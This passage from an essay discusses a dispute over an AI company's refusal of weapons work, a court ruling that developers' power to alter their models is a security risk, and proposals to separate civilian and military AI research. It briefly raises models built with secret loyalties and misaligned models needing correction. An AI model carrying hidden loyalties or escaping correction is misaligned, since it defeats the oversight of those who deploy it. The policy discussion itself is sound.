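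The dispute is a clear case of an AI safety company taking weapons seriously, and the results so far are discouraging. The Pentagon turned to other companies' models, so Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier AI out of military systems. Anthropic may also have lost the chance to observe how its model behaved in them. This gives some support to the critics who feared that a fight over weapons would use up goodwill. But the dispute also made the terms of military contracts a public issue, and the Pentagon would find it harder to replace several companies that refused together than to replace one.

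The court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could disable its software during a war or build in the secret loyalties that Forethought warns about. But a developer that can change a model can also correct it if it turns out to be misaligned. If armed forces insist on models that developers cannot change, they will need their own experts to find and fix misalignment.

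Some researchers would separate civilian and military AI work further. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes that universities and other institutions disclose military funding and keep civilian and military staff, models and computers apart. It also proposes international rules on when a civilian data centre or model becomes a legitimate military target. Separation would protect researchers from unknowingly contributing to weapons. But it could leave military models with people who have less contact with AI safety research, unless armed forces hired their own safety researchers.
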